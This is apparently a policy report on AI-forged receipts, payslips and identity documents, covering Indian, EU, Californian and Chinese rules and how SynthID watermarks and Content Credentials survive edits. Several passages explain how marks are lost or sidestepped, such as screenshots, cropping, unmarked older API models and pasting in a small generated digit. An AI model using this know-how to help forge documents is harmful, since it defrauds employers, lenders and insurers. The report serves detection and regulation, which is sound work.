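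Providers have an incentive to block too much. A provider that lets forgeries through puts its safe harbour at risk, but Kothari (2026), of the law firm LegaLogic, says in *India's New Frontier In Digital Content And AI Regulation* that removing material in compliance with the rules does not breach the safe harbour's conditions. Kothari worries about false positives, although the rules also require proportionate measures and human oversight of automated tools. Managing IP's *Regulating synthetically generated information* reports that MeitY will apply the rules to a platform as a whole and not post by post. This suggests that a provider would not lose its protection for missing one forged payslip, but the same article warns that platforms may respond by removing anything ambiguous.

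The threat of losing safe harbour is also weaker against a company whose own model generates the image. Safe harbour protects a company from liability for third parties' content, and a court might decide that a payslip produced by the company's model is the company's own content. If so, the company had no protection to lose. Lawyers also disagree about who must comply. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas finds it unclear whether the duty covers large language models, while Kothari states that it covers AI tools for generating and editing images, and ChatGPT combines a large language model with such tools.

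### Does a payslip depict a person or an event?

The duty to block false documents applies only to SGI, which must depict an individual or an event. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates emphasises this condition. A national identity card with a photo easily meets it. A payslip is a less clear case because it shows nobody's face. A lawyer could argue that it portrays an event, the payment of a salary, but the drafters evidently had deepfakes in mind.

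In its official FAQs, MeitY takes the broad view that fake certificates, fake official letters, forged IDs and fabricated electronic records do not qualify for the document exception and are unlawful SGI. That does not necessarily follow, because a picture can fall outside the exception without meeting the definition of SGI. The FAQs are the ministry's interpretation, and a court could disagree. MeitY also confirms that pure text is never SGI. This duty may therefore cover a picture of a fake payslip but not the same payslip written by a chatbot as a text file, though the older rules on unlawful content still apply to the text.

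So India's rule is clearest for identity cards and most doubtful for the receipts and payslips that make up much of the everyday fraud.

### Arrests since the rules took effect

Police cases show that people in India are still making false documents. These cases can't show how often the filters work, because users whose requests fail aren't arrested.

Two cases from September 2026 involve ChatGPT. The Marathi news outlet Pudhari (2026) reported that police in Baramati, Maharashtra, opened a case against a man who allegedly used it to make an income certificate for a woman's ration-card paperwork. An income certificate is an official document used to obtain public benefits, so a forged one falls under MeitY's "fake certificates". In Mumbai, police told a court that a man had used ChatGPT to fake an identity card from the Prime Minister's Office, according to Hindustan Times' *Mumbai man used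 ChatGPT to fake PMO ID ‘to boost social standing’* (2026). *Mumbai Fake PMO ID Case* (Apraj, 2026) reports that police say the 24-year-old had been making such documents since 2025, so some of them may predate the rules.

In other cases the forgers do not appear to have used a large provider. Free Press Journal's *Cyber Racket Busted In Delhi For Selling Fake Aadhaar, PAN Online* (2026) reports that Delhi police arrested two men in May over a website that generated forged Aadhaar cards (India's biometric identity card), PAN cards (which carry a taxpayer's number) and voter IDs. The duty arguably applied to the website too, but a service that exists to sell forgeries will not install a filter against them. Rediff's *How A Class 7 Dropout Forged Aadhaar, PAN Cards For Easy Money* (2026) reports an arrest in Hyderabad, where the owner of a photocopy shop allegedly altered Aadhaar and PAN cards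 with online software. His customers wanted jobs, SIM cards or access to government schemes.

All four cases are against people who made or sold the documents. Nishith Desai Associates also mention a MeitY notice to an AI provider, Grok, that raised the duty to report offences, but they do not connect it with forged documents.

Tests would be better evidence of compliance than arrests. AI or Not's audit, which obtained identity documents from all 16 image models it tried, came out in June, more than three months after the Indian rules took effect. But it did not test compliance with Indian law, and a provider could filter requests from India more strictly than those from elsewhere. A proper test would count how often a provider refuses requests from Indian accounts to change the name, number or photo on sample Aadhaar and PAN cards. It would also include honest requests, such as blacking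 out the number on one's own card.

### Which documents resemble banknotes

Banknotes are unusually easy to protect because each currency has few designs, and a single authority controls them and has a strong reason to help. Passports and national identity cards have most of these advantages, while receipts and payslips have almost none.

| | Banknotes | Passports and national identity cards | Payslips, invoices and receipts |
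|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | One authority per currency | One government per country | Any employer or shop |
| Design | A few fixed designs | Fixed layout, with different details for each holder | No fixed form |
| Honest reasons to edit a picture | Art and advertising | Hiding a number, cropping, translating | Many, including correcting mistakes |
| Who could supply samples or a detector | Central banks, which have done so | The issuing government | Nobody for the whole category |

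Driving licences belong in the middle column, though some countries have many designs because states or provinces issue them. India's income certificates are harder to place. They are official, but many local offices issue them, and a provider may never have seen the form.

For the middle column, governments could reasonably require providers to refuse any change to the name, number, date or photo on a closed list of official documents, whatever reason the user gives. This would remove the weakness that AI or Not found when its testers presented their requests as professional work. It would also protect countries that providers' staff may overlook. Dismislab's test, in which Claude would edit only the Bangladeshi card, may be an example of such a gap, though the famous faces on the other two cards could also explain the result.

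Besides the list, a government would have to supply every design of each document that is still valid. Many passports last ten years, so several designs from one country may be in use at once. It would also have to supply sample images, some scanned flat and others photographed at an angle or in bad light. The samples would need invented holders, because sharing real people's passports would create a privacy problem. Passports are the easiest documents to recognise because the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard puts two lines of machine-readable text, each 44 characters long, on the photo page, and software can look for those lines whichever country issued the passport. Identity cards vary more than passports.

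Governments could also copy the central banks and build a watermark into the printed background of their documents, but that would take much longer. The central banks needed about ten years to get from a study group to detection in Photoshop. If passports took as long, it would be another ten years before the last unmarked one expired. A watermark would also help only when the forger starts from a picture of a genuine document. A passport that a model draws from nothing may have no watermark, so the provider would still have to compare the finished picture with the samples.

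A classifier trained on samples could be ready much sooner than a detector that looks for a deliberate signal, but it would make more mistakes. If it mistook one ordinary picture in 10,000 for an identity document, it would raise 400,000 false alarms a week across the 4 billion images that OpenAI's models produce. If the filter blocked only when the user also asked for a new name, number, date or portrait, and one in a thousand false alarms came with such a request, 400 would remain. Both rates are assumptions, but they show why the filter should check the requested edit as well as the document. People could then still hide their passport number before emailing a copy to a hotel. Photoshop's treatment of banknotes would be too restrictive here, because it stops users from opening the file for any purpose.

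Police trainers, film-makers and companies that build fraud detectors have legitimate reasons to want realistic fake passports. A provider that blocks these images could still give such users access after checking who they are, or supply documents for an invented country.

### Who would write the list

The February rules come with no government-provided tools, Managing IP notes, and Freshfields lists the scope of "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" as an open question. A government list with samples and a published test would largely answer that question for identity documents, because a provider could show how many forgeries it had blocked and how many honest edits it had allowed.

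MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), published on 30 March, proposed requiring intermediaries to follow the ministry's written clarifications, directions and codes of practice as part of the due diligence on which safe harbour depends. Each direction would have to name its legal basis, specify the intermediaries it covered and be consistent with the Act and the rules. The ministry could use that power to publish a list of documents starting with Aadhaar cards, PAN cards, voter IDs and passports, though the draft does not mention one.

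The same power is the best argument against leaving the list to a ministry. Officials who can add a document by written order could add leaked government papers or a letterhead that satirists imitate. The banknote scheme carried less of this risk because it covered only money, but its secrecy would be a bad model for a longer list. Legislators could fix the categories in a statute and require the government to publish every addition, while keeping the detector's workings confidential.

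A closed list would not stop the Delhi website or the Hyderabad photocopy shop. It is still worth having for identity documents, because it would turn away perhaps one honest user for every 16 forgeries it blocked. This holds even if most of the blocked forgers succeeded elsewhere.

Payslips and receipts can't go on the list, no matter who writes it, because nobody could supply samples for every employer and restaurant. A second requirement in India's rules might apply to some of them. A service must put a prominent label on any SGI it is allowed to produce and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. The draft of October 2025 would have made the label cover at least 10% of a picture, but the final rules let the service choose the size. A large label across the $84 dinner receipt would make it useless as an expense claim but also spoil the film crew's prop. A small label in the corner would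 suit the film crew better, but the employee could crop it out.

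## The European Union's duty to mark AI-edited images

The European Union requires a mark that only software can read, which avoids the drawbacks of a visible label. Article 50(2) of its AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the European Commission treats marking and detection as a single obligation, so a company that marks its images but offers no means of detection has not complied.

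The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000.

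It was unclear whether the later date applied to products such as ChatGPT, which was on the market before August but received new image models in September and November. OpenAI could have argued that it had only updated an old system, and a regulator could have replied that each launch was a new system. The question now matters only for pictures made between August and December.

The Act binds whoever offers the finished system under their own name. If the employee used a photo-retouching app, the app's maker must ensure the image is marked, even though the model came from another company. The maker may rely on the model developer's watermark but remains responsible if that watermark is inadequate. A company that supplies only a model has no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to build in marking. Open-source systems must comply too.

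### Four edits to a document

Whether a particular edit needs a mark depends on two exceptions. They cover systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" and systems that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, or its meaning. The Commission approved guidelines interpreting both exceptions in July, and the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains the full text. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They include no example of a forged document, so applying them to invoices and identity cards requires some inference.

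| Edit | Closest guidance from the Commission | Must the company mark the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Straightening a scanned invoice | Levelling a horizon and minor cropping are exempt | No |
| Sharpening it | Sharpening for clarity is exempt | No, unless a figure changes |
| Changing one digit in the total | No example; the test is whether the meaning changes | Almost certainly |
| Replacing the photo on an identity card | Face replacement needs a mark | Yes |

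Sharpening a scanned invoice can change its total. If the scan is so blurred that a 3 could be an 8, a model that redraws the picture may produce the wrong digit. The exceptions to the marking duty depend on what the system did to the content, whatever the user intended, so a picture altered this way should carry a mark, though the provider would have trouble noticing that it needed one.

The exception to the marking duty covers only systems that leave both the input and "the semantics thereof" substantially unaltered. Changing the 1 in €1,200 to a 7 falls outside the exception, even though it affects a tiny share of the pixels, because a claim for €7,200 means something different from a claim for €1,200. By the same reasoning, an image needs a mark if the system erases a "void" stamp from a cheque, but not if it erases only a dust spot.

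Point 68 of the guidelines places short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters outside Article 50(2), but only where the output is itself a short sequence, such as a single word or a caption. A company whose system changed a digit on an invoice to a 7 might rely on this exclusion by arguing that the system produced only the 7, but the user receives a picture of the whole invoice.

Point 68 could help a forger who asks a model for a small image of a 7 in the invoice's typeface, then pastes it in with ordinary software. The Commission also excludes "icon-scale graphics", which might describe the 7, and the forger would have assembled the finished invoice himself. This method takes more skill than typing an instruction, so it would probably deter the casual forgers who make up most of AppZen's data.

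Point 68 also excludes output that passes only between machines, with no human exposure. This exclusion doesn't apply when an employee submits an altered receipt to an employer whose software pays small claims without a manager's review, because the employee saw the receipt when the model produced it.

### Marking everything

The exceptions allow a company to leave a straightened invoice unmarked, but don't require it to. Marking every picture is simpler, because using the exceptions means working out which edits changed a picture's meaning. Many companies will probably mark everything, which would limit what a lender or insurer can learn from a mark.

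Suppose customers run 1,000 invoices through an AI editor before sending them to an insurer. They straighten or sharpen 980 and change the amount on 20. If the editor marks only edits that change an invoice's meaning, the insurer receives 20 marked invoices and has good reason to question all of them. If the editor marks every edit, the insurer receives 1,000 marked invoices, of which 2% are forgeries, so the mark is a much weaker sign of fraud.

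Honest customers also suffer if insurers treat every marked invoice as suspect. The visa applicant's translated invoice should escape marking under a strict reading of the exceptions, since the Commission counts AI translations of text as exempt. The café owner's receipt with a corrected date would be marked in any case, because the date is part of what a receipt means. The film crew would hardly notice a hidden mark, since it doesn't show on camera.

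To apply the exceptions precisely, a company needs software that can tell a straightened invoice from one with a new total. That software would also help the company refuse the second kind of edit and enforce its own rule against fraud.

### How strong the mark must be

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. In the Commission's interpretation, a solution is effective if the detector finds the company's marks and people can use the result to recognise AI-made content. It is reliable if it distinguishes that content from other pictures in ordinary conditions, and robust if it still does so after common alterations or a deliberate attack. It is interoperable if detection works across companies, so a lender doesn't need to know which tool a forger used.

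Companies must meet these standards only "as far as this is technically feasible". They may take account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission interprets feasibility as an objective standard, so a small company can't use its lack of expertise as an excuse, but no company has to adopt a technique that is still experimental. Companies must also update their solutions as the technology improves.

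This qualification matters for receipts. If somebody prints a forged receipt, crumples it and photographs it, and no available watermark survives this, the employer receives a forgery with no readable mark, but the provider has still complied. The duty therefore requires only the best practical mark, which may not be enough for the employer.

### The forger's own duty to label

Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. A deployer who uses AI to make a deep fake must disclose, in a way people can see or hear, that the content is artificial. The deployer can't rely on the hidden mark for this, since a viewer needs software to find it.

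The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission describes objects as realistic, inanimate material items, such as buildings, artworks and consumer goods. A paper receipt or a passport is also a material item, but a payslip that has only ever been a PDF fits that description less clearly. The same problem arises in India, where synthetic content must depict a person or an event.

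The Commission reads "existing" in the definition of a deep fake to include anything that could plausibly exist, which would cover a receipt from an invented restaurant. The picture must also falsely appear authentic or truthful. Truthfulness includes factual correctness, and a receipt showing $84 for a $48 dinner is factually wrong. The audience's expectations also count, so a prop that appears only in a film is probably not a deep fake. The deployer's intention to deceive is irrelevant. A forged photo of a paper document or an identity card therefore probably meets the definition, though the Commission gives no such example. Its closest example is an AI-made picture in an advertisement that misleads buyers about a product.

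Most document forgers escape the labelling duty because it does not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. For example, a tenant who uses AI to raise the salary on her payslip does not have to label the image, nor does a policyholder who uses it to inflate a repair bill.

The employee with the dinner receipt is a harder case. Her claim arises from her job, but she is hardly acting for her employer when she cheats it. The Commission also treats an activity as professional if a person regularly makes money from it. That might cover the employee in AppZen's data who submitted 45 fakes, and would certainly cover a gang that sells forged identity cards.

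Criminal gangs will not label their forged identity cards as AI-generated, because a labelled forgery is useless to them. Extending the labelling duty to private users would do little to reduce document fraud for the same reason, and deceiving a lender with a false payslip is already a crime. The hidden mark is more promising because it doesn't depend on the forger's cooperation. The AI system's provider must add it even when the user has no duty to label the image, as in the Commission's example of a personal Christmas card containing deep fakes.

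### A mark that names nobody

The hidden mark shows how a picture was made but does not identify the person who made it. The Commission writes in point 94 of the guidelines that, under EU data protection law, companies should not process information about the creator for marking and detection.

In the dinner example this does not harm the employer, because it knows who filed the claim. A lender deceived by an applicant with a stolen identity could use a detector to learn that AI had altered the payslip, but it would need the company's account records to find out who had asked for the change. It would probably have to go through the police or a court to get them.

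Identity checks on customers could make those records more useful, but Article 50 doesn't require any. This protects people with good reasons for anonymity, such as satirists and journalists' sources. Most people who edit pictures have done nothing to justify putting their names in the file.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves companies to work out how to meet its four standards. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June, contains more specific commitments drafted by independent experts appointed by the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. Signing the code is voluntary.

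A provider that signs agrees to mark images in two layers because no single technique yet meets all four standards. One layer is signed and time-stamped metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, fits that description. The other layer is an invisible watermark. A provider may switch to a different technique if it can prove that the new one works at least as well.

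Signatories also promise to keep any metadata marks already on an uploaded picture, as far as they can. If a forger alters a payslip with one company's tool and cleans it up with another's, the second tool should not discard the first tool's marks. Signatories must prohibit tampering with the metadata in their terms or documentation, and may not offer or promote tools meant to get around the marks.

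Signatories must let people check whether a picture came from their system. The check must normally be free, but a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists and researchers always get unlimited free access, but banks, insurers and employers don't, so a small provider could charge a lender that checks thousands of payslips. Signatories must delete an uploaded document as soon as the check is finished, which should reassure lenders that upload their customers' bank statements.

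The results must indicate, where feasible, whether they rest on metadata or on a watermark. They may also show which part of the picture AI changed, and the metadata may record the type of edit. These two optional features are probably the most valuable in the Code against document fraud, because they would let a claims handler distinguish a straightened invoice from one with a new total. Companies may also keep fingerprints of their output, which are condensed descriptions that can identify a picture after somebody has stripped its marks. But users must have control over what a company logs and how long it keeps it, so a forger might be able to limit the record of a forgery.

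The robustness commitment lists changes a forged receipt is likely to undergo, including screenshots, cropping, compression, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also assess deliberate attempts to remove or copy marks. The Code sets no minimum detection rate for any of these. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own and keep records that regulators may inspect. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques may work less well on very small content, which could matter when an edit changes a single digit.

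By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They could adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, put readable information in each picture that identifies which detector to use, or share a single detection service. Until then, a lender may have to try several detectors on one payslip, since it rarely knows which tool an applicant used.

The Commission concluded on 8 July that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, endorsed that view the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Under the Code, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Regulators will focus on whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and may reduce a fine if it has. A company that does not sign must prove compliance another way,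 for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission's list of signatories. Only 103 of them signed the section for providers, and that count overstates how many image-model providers are covered, because it includes Lufthansa, Barcelona's provincial council and companies that sell detection software. But OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux image models, are on the list.

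xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Stability AI, Amazon and ByteDance are not. Neither is Recraft. It and xAI are two of the four companies whose models made the most convincing identity documents in AI or Not's audit.

A company's absence from the list of signatories doesn't show that its pictures lack marks. Adobe, for example, helped to create Content Credentials. Article 50 applies to any company that offers an image system in the EU, whether or not it signs. It also applies to a company that offers nothing in the EU if people use its output there, unless that use is unforeseeable or unauthorised. The list is a better guide to which companies have promised a free detector and shared access by February.

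### Who can enforce the duty

The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National market surveillance authorities supervise most others, including many retouching apps. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so an employer that found no mark on a forged receipt could ask a regulator to investigate, although a fine would not reimburse the employer.

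One unmarked forgery would prove little about whether a provider had complied, because the forger may have removed the mark or used a tool the law doesn't cover. A regulator would have to test the provider's system by using it to edit a set of receipts, taking screenshots and printouts of them, and counting how many the provider's detector recognised.

As of early December, regulators have had four months to act against new systems and only days to act against older ones. The European Commission's overview page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, names the responsible authorities but describes no cases, though the Commission would not normally announce one there. The first decision on an edited document could settle whether a changed digit needs a mark.

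### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, imposes similar duties on companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect. The companies must embed a hidden disclosure and offer the public a free detection tool. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must include the company's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. The EU's Code encourages companies to record the name and time but does not require it.

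EU and California law differ most over API customers. In the EU, the maker of the retouching app is responsible to the regulator for the app's output. In California, a company that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to add the disclosure. If the company learns that the licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This could work faster than an official investigation, but it depends on the company finding out about the removal, and the law gives it no particular reason to check.

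China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible label on many kinds of AI-made content and a hidden label in the file's metadata that includes the service's name or code. A service may provide a picture without the visible label if the user asks for it and the service's terms make the user responsible for labelling. The service must then keep records for at least six months, including information about who received the picture. A forger would need the unlabelled version, so the service would have a record of the forger's request as well as the film crew's.

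## SynthID and Content Credentials on a forged receipt

A hidden mark can expose the employee's $84 receipt only if the provider added one, it survives until she files her claim, and her employer's software checks for it. If she made the edit in ChatGPT, the receipt she downloads should have two marks, because OpenAI adds both Content Credentials and Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT and its API.

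### A signed statement in the file

Content Credentials follow an open standard from C2PA, a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. OpenAI's software attaches a short statement, called a manifest, to the receipt. The manifest records which tool made the file, when, and what the tool did. The software also calculates a hash of the picture, a code that would change if anyone altered the picture, and signs the manifest with a key that only OpenAI holds. Anyone can check the signature against OpenAI's public certificate.

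If the employee retouches the picture afterwards, the hash no longer matches, and if she rewrites the statement, the signature fails. But if she removes the manifest, the file looks like an ordinary photo that never had one. Even an intact manifest doesn't prove that the picture is truthful. It shows who signed the file, and the reader must decide whether to trust the signer, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study of these methods.

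OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists four states for a manifest: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. OpenAI's check returns "detected" only if the manifest is trusted or valid, names OpenAI as its issuer and records an AI-generation step. If the employee passes the receipt through another company's editor, and that editor replaces the manifest with its own, the result will be "not detected". The issuer field may still name the other company, so an employer that automates the check would miss a useful clue if its software read only the overall result.

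### A signal in the pixels

A watermark can outlast the manifest because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google DeepMind trains together. The encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture by amounts too small to notice. The decoder gives any picture a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked it.

In the paper's notation, x is a picture, f(x) is the same picture after marking, and τ is an ordinary change such as a crop or compression. The encoder and decoder are trained to make as few mistakes as possible in recognising τ(f(x)) as marked and τ(x) as unmarked. Training must also satisfy d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, which limits the visible difference between the original and the marked picture to a small amount ε. A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

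The detector then needs a cut-off score. Gowal and colleagues set it by scoring a collection of pictures that they know to be unmarked and comparing each new picture with them. If k of the n unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is

p = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose only 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score as high as the employee's receipt. Then p is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. A detector that flags every picture with p at or below 0.1% will flag the receipt, and will wrongly flag about one in 1,000 unmarked pictures. A stricter cut-off would lead to fewer false accusations but more missed forgeries. The researchers run a similar test against marked pictures, and the detector can abstain when the two tests leave the answer unclear.

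The error rate holds only if the comparison images resemble those the detector is later used on. A cut-off that works for holiday photos may be wrong for receipts, and OpenAI's help page gives no false-positive rate for any kind of image.

Receipts are also hard to watermark because they are mostly plain paper with black print, and changes are harder to hide in an image with little structure. Gowal and colleagues treat black-and-white and nearly uniform images as special cases, and note that a provider can choose to leave a nearly uniform image unmarked. Young and colleagues find no robust technique for images made only of pure black and pure white. A phone photo with creases, a shadow and some tablecloth has more structure in which to hide a watermark than a clean scan of the same receipt.

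### From a White House pledge to a public detector

In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House they would develop ways to show users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarks, but set no deadline. Google announced SynthID the following month, and by October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In *SynthID Detector*, Kohli (2025) announced a portal for checking Google's marks, at first open to journalists and early testers. The European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight reports that Google later built the check into Gemini, Chrome and Search.

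OpenAI moved more slowly. It began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024 and also announced an invisible watermark, but it had not released one by October 2025, according to Gowal and colleagues. During the 2025 wave of fake receipts, ChatGPT's images therefore carried only Content Credentials, which a screenshot removes.

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI said it had adopted SynthID, and it opened a public page for checking images (OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026)). The watermark was already in use by then. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026), an independent test from the Alan Turing Institute, examined 200 ChatGPT Images 2.0 pictures posted on X. None of those posted in the model's first four days had a readable watermark, and the first marks appeared on 25 April.

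OpenAI opened an API for automated checks on 31 July, two days before the EU's marking duty took effect. California's law, which also took effect in August, requires a provider's detection tool to support an API, as TechInformed explains. OpenAI took 33 months to turn its pledge into a working watermark, which it released months before binding rules applied, and it released the API only days before. I think the legal deadline influenced OpenAI more than its pledge did, though Google's early start shows that a company can keep such a pledge without a deadline.

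### Receipts that never get a mark

Whether the employee's file has both SynthID and Content Credentials depends on how she accessed the model. OpenAI lists the gaps on its help page, and is more open about them there than in its announcements.

If she used the photo-retouching app, it may have run on gpt-image-1 or gpt-image-1.5. OpenAI doesn't mark API output from these older models because it plans to retire them soon, so the receipt could have no mark. This gap should close once the models are retired. There is a second gap for apps that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where watermark coverage varies by model and type of content. OpenAI refers customers who want details to Microsoft. The app's maker can also remove the manifest by accident, for instance by converting every picture to a smaller file, and OpenAI advises API customers to test files after processing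 them.

PDFs matter more for invoices and payslips than for dinner receipts. PDFs exported from supported OpenAI tools have Content Credentials but no watermark, so saving a page as an image leaves nothing to detect. The public page accepts PDFs, but OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether the API does. The help page says it does, while the developer guide lists only images and audio.

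OpenAI's checker looks only for signals associated with OpenAI, so it does not cover a receipt that the employee edited with another company's model, even if that company also uses SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as SynthID partners.

Because of these gaps, a missing signal proves nothing to the employer. The image could be an honest photo, a forgery from an older or rival model, or a forgery whose marks did not survive.

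### From the download to the expense claim

Most people don't file the exact picture they downloaded. The employee might screenshot the picture, send it to herself through a messaging app, or crop it to the edges of the paper. Any of these can destroy the manifest without her knowing it existed. In Ali's sample, every picture had lost its Content Credentials because X strips metadata from uploads.

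The watermark does much better in Google's own test. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 everyday photographs with SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, and put them through 30 ordinary changes, including rotation, cropping, compression and colour filters. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector recognised 99.98% of the marked photos, and 99.72% when each change was at its harshest. The seven rival systems recognised between 66% and 91% at ordinary strengths, and most failed badly on spatial changes such as crops and rotations.

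Google had an interest in the result, and it tested photographs rather than documents. OpenAI's help page is more cautious, warning that cropping, added noise, JPEG conversion and screenshots can all make an image's signals harder to detect. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says the mark usually survives compression and rescaling but may disappear after many alterations.

Ali's study is the best independent evidence on OpenAI's pictures. OpenAI's checker found the watermark in 36 of the 55 pictures posted from 25 April onwards, or 65%. With so few pictures, the true share could be from about 52% to 77%. The 65% figure probably understates how well the watermark survives, because some pictures may have been made before OpenAI switched it on, and the rollout may have been gradual. Ali also relied on posts on X to identify which model made each picture.

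The same test found no watermark in 200 genuine photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but 200 photos are too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The true rate could be as high as 1.83%, and confirming 0.1% at the same level of confidence would take about 3,700 genuine photos with no false positives.

Studies of other companies' marks are less reassuring. The British regulator Ofcom's *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) reports that basic edits often removed the watermarks in its three tests of open-source tools, which is consistent with the weak scores of SynthID's rivals in Google's comparison. People often crop receipts for legitimate reasons, but a Reuters analysis found that Meta's detector missed Meta's own images after cropping, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the detector was a preview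 and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

Public evidence is thinnest for photographs of a screen, one of the two tricks that defeat metadata checks. Such a photograph combines a tilt, glare, a new grid of pixels and another round of compression. Google's closest test applied several changes at once at their harshest settings. SynthID-O still recognised 98% of marked images, while no rival managed more than 56%. Academic researchers designed one of those rivals, StegaStamp, to survive printing and rephotographing, but human raters saw more flaws in its pictures than in those of any other system.

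A stronger watermark could be worth some loss of image quality on documents. A receipt's appearance matters little, so a provider that recognises one could strengthen the mark and accept slight mottling on the paper. OpenAI already strengthens its text watermark in languages where detection is harder. A skilled attacker can still remove a watermark, but an employee padding a dinner bill is unlikely to try.

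### Who may read the mark

Even if the watermark survives, the employer sees an ordinary photo and learns of the mark only if somebody checks the file. A finance clerk can upload receipts one at a time to OpenAI's public page, which suits a claim that already looks odd. Checking every claim requires the API, which is free but has strict rate limits.

OpenAI invites newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators to apply for higher limits through its *Content Provenance API* page. The programme generally excludes routine commercial fraud prevention. OpenAI also excludes companies that would resell the checks within a packaged service, according to its help page. This particularly affects small employers, which rely on expense-software firms to examine their claims. Customers with an OpenAI account director can ask for other arrangements, so a large bank may be able to get access that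 a small lender cannot. The EU's Code does not guarantee relying parties unlimited access either.

OpenAI has reasons to limit access to its detector. Anyone who can query a detector without limit can use its answers to learn how to defeat it. Young and colleagues want providers to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before they open detectors to the public. Running a detector can also cost more than adding watermarks. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, since a provider marks a picture once and many people may check it.

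Neither reason justifies excluding fraud prevention as a category. OpenAI could verify a lender or an expense-software firm, bind it by contract, charge it to cover the cost, return only a yes or no, and watch for repeated queries on near-identical pictures, which suggest an attack. OpenAI is willing to consider newsrooms, which pose some of the same risk. The strongest argument for a duty is that OpenAI controls the only public check for its own marks, so nobody else can offer this service. Without bulk access, the relying parties that lose money to forged receipts get little benefit from the marks OpenAI already adds.

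I would therefore require providers to offer bulk checks, at cost, to verified relying parties and to the firms that screen documents for them. The duty would need privacy terms, because lenders would be sending applicants' payslips to an AI company. OpenAI says it does not train on files submitted for checking and stores them only if the law requires it, but the checks are not eligible for its "Zero Data Retention" setting, which a cautious lender might want.

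Access to a detector is of little use if it works badly. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran 243 tests of the tools that AI companies offer. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the detectors that did exist recognised every image from its own company's generator. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini whether a doctored photo from the White House contained SynthID, it got contradictory answers. A chatbot is a poor way to offer detection to employers, who need the same answer every time they check the same file.

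Even organisations with large engineering teams have neglected to read marks. In 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on five major platforms over three weeks and found that the platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-made content, despite promising for years to do so. Its second audit, in March 2026, found improvement on every platform except Instagram (Indicator).

### Honest edits get the same mark

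The employer has found OpenAI's watermark on the receipt, but this does not show that the employee changed the total. The encoder marks the finished picture whatever the instruction was, so a colleague who only asked ChatGPT to brighten and straighten an accurate receipt would get the same watermark. OpenAI warns that a signal does not show how much its tools changed, or even whether the model was editing a picture the user supplied.

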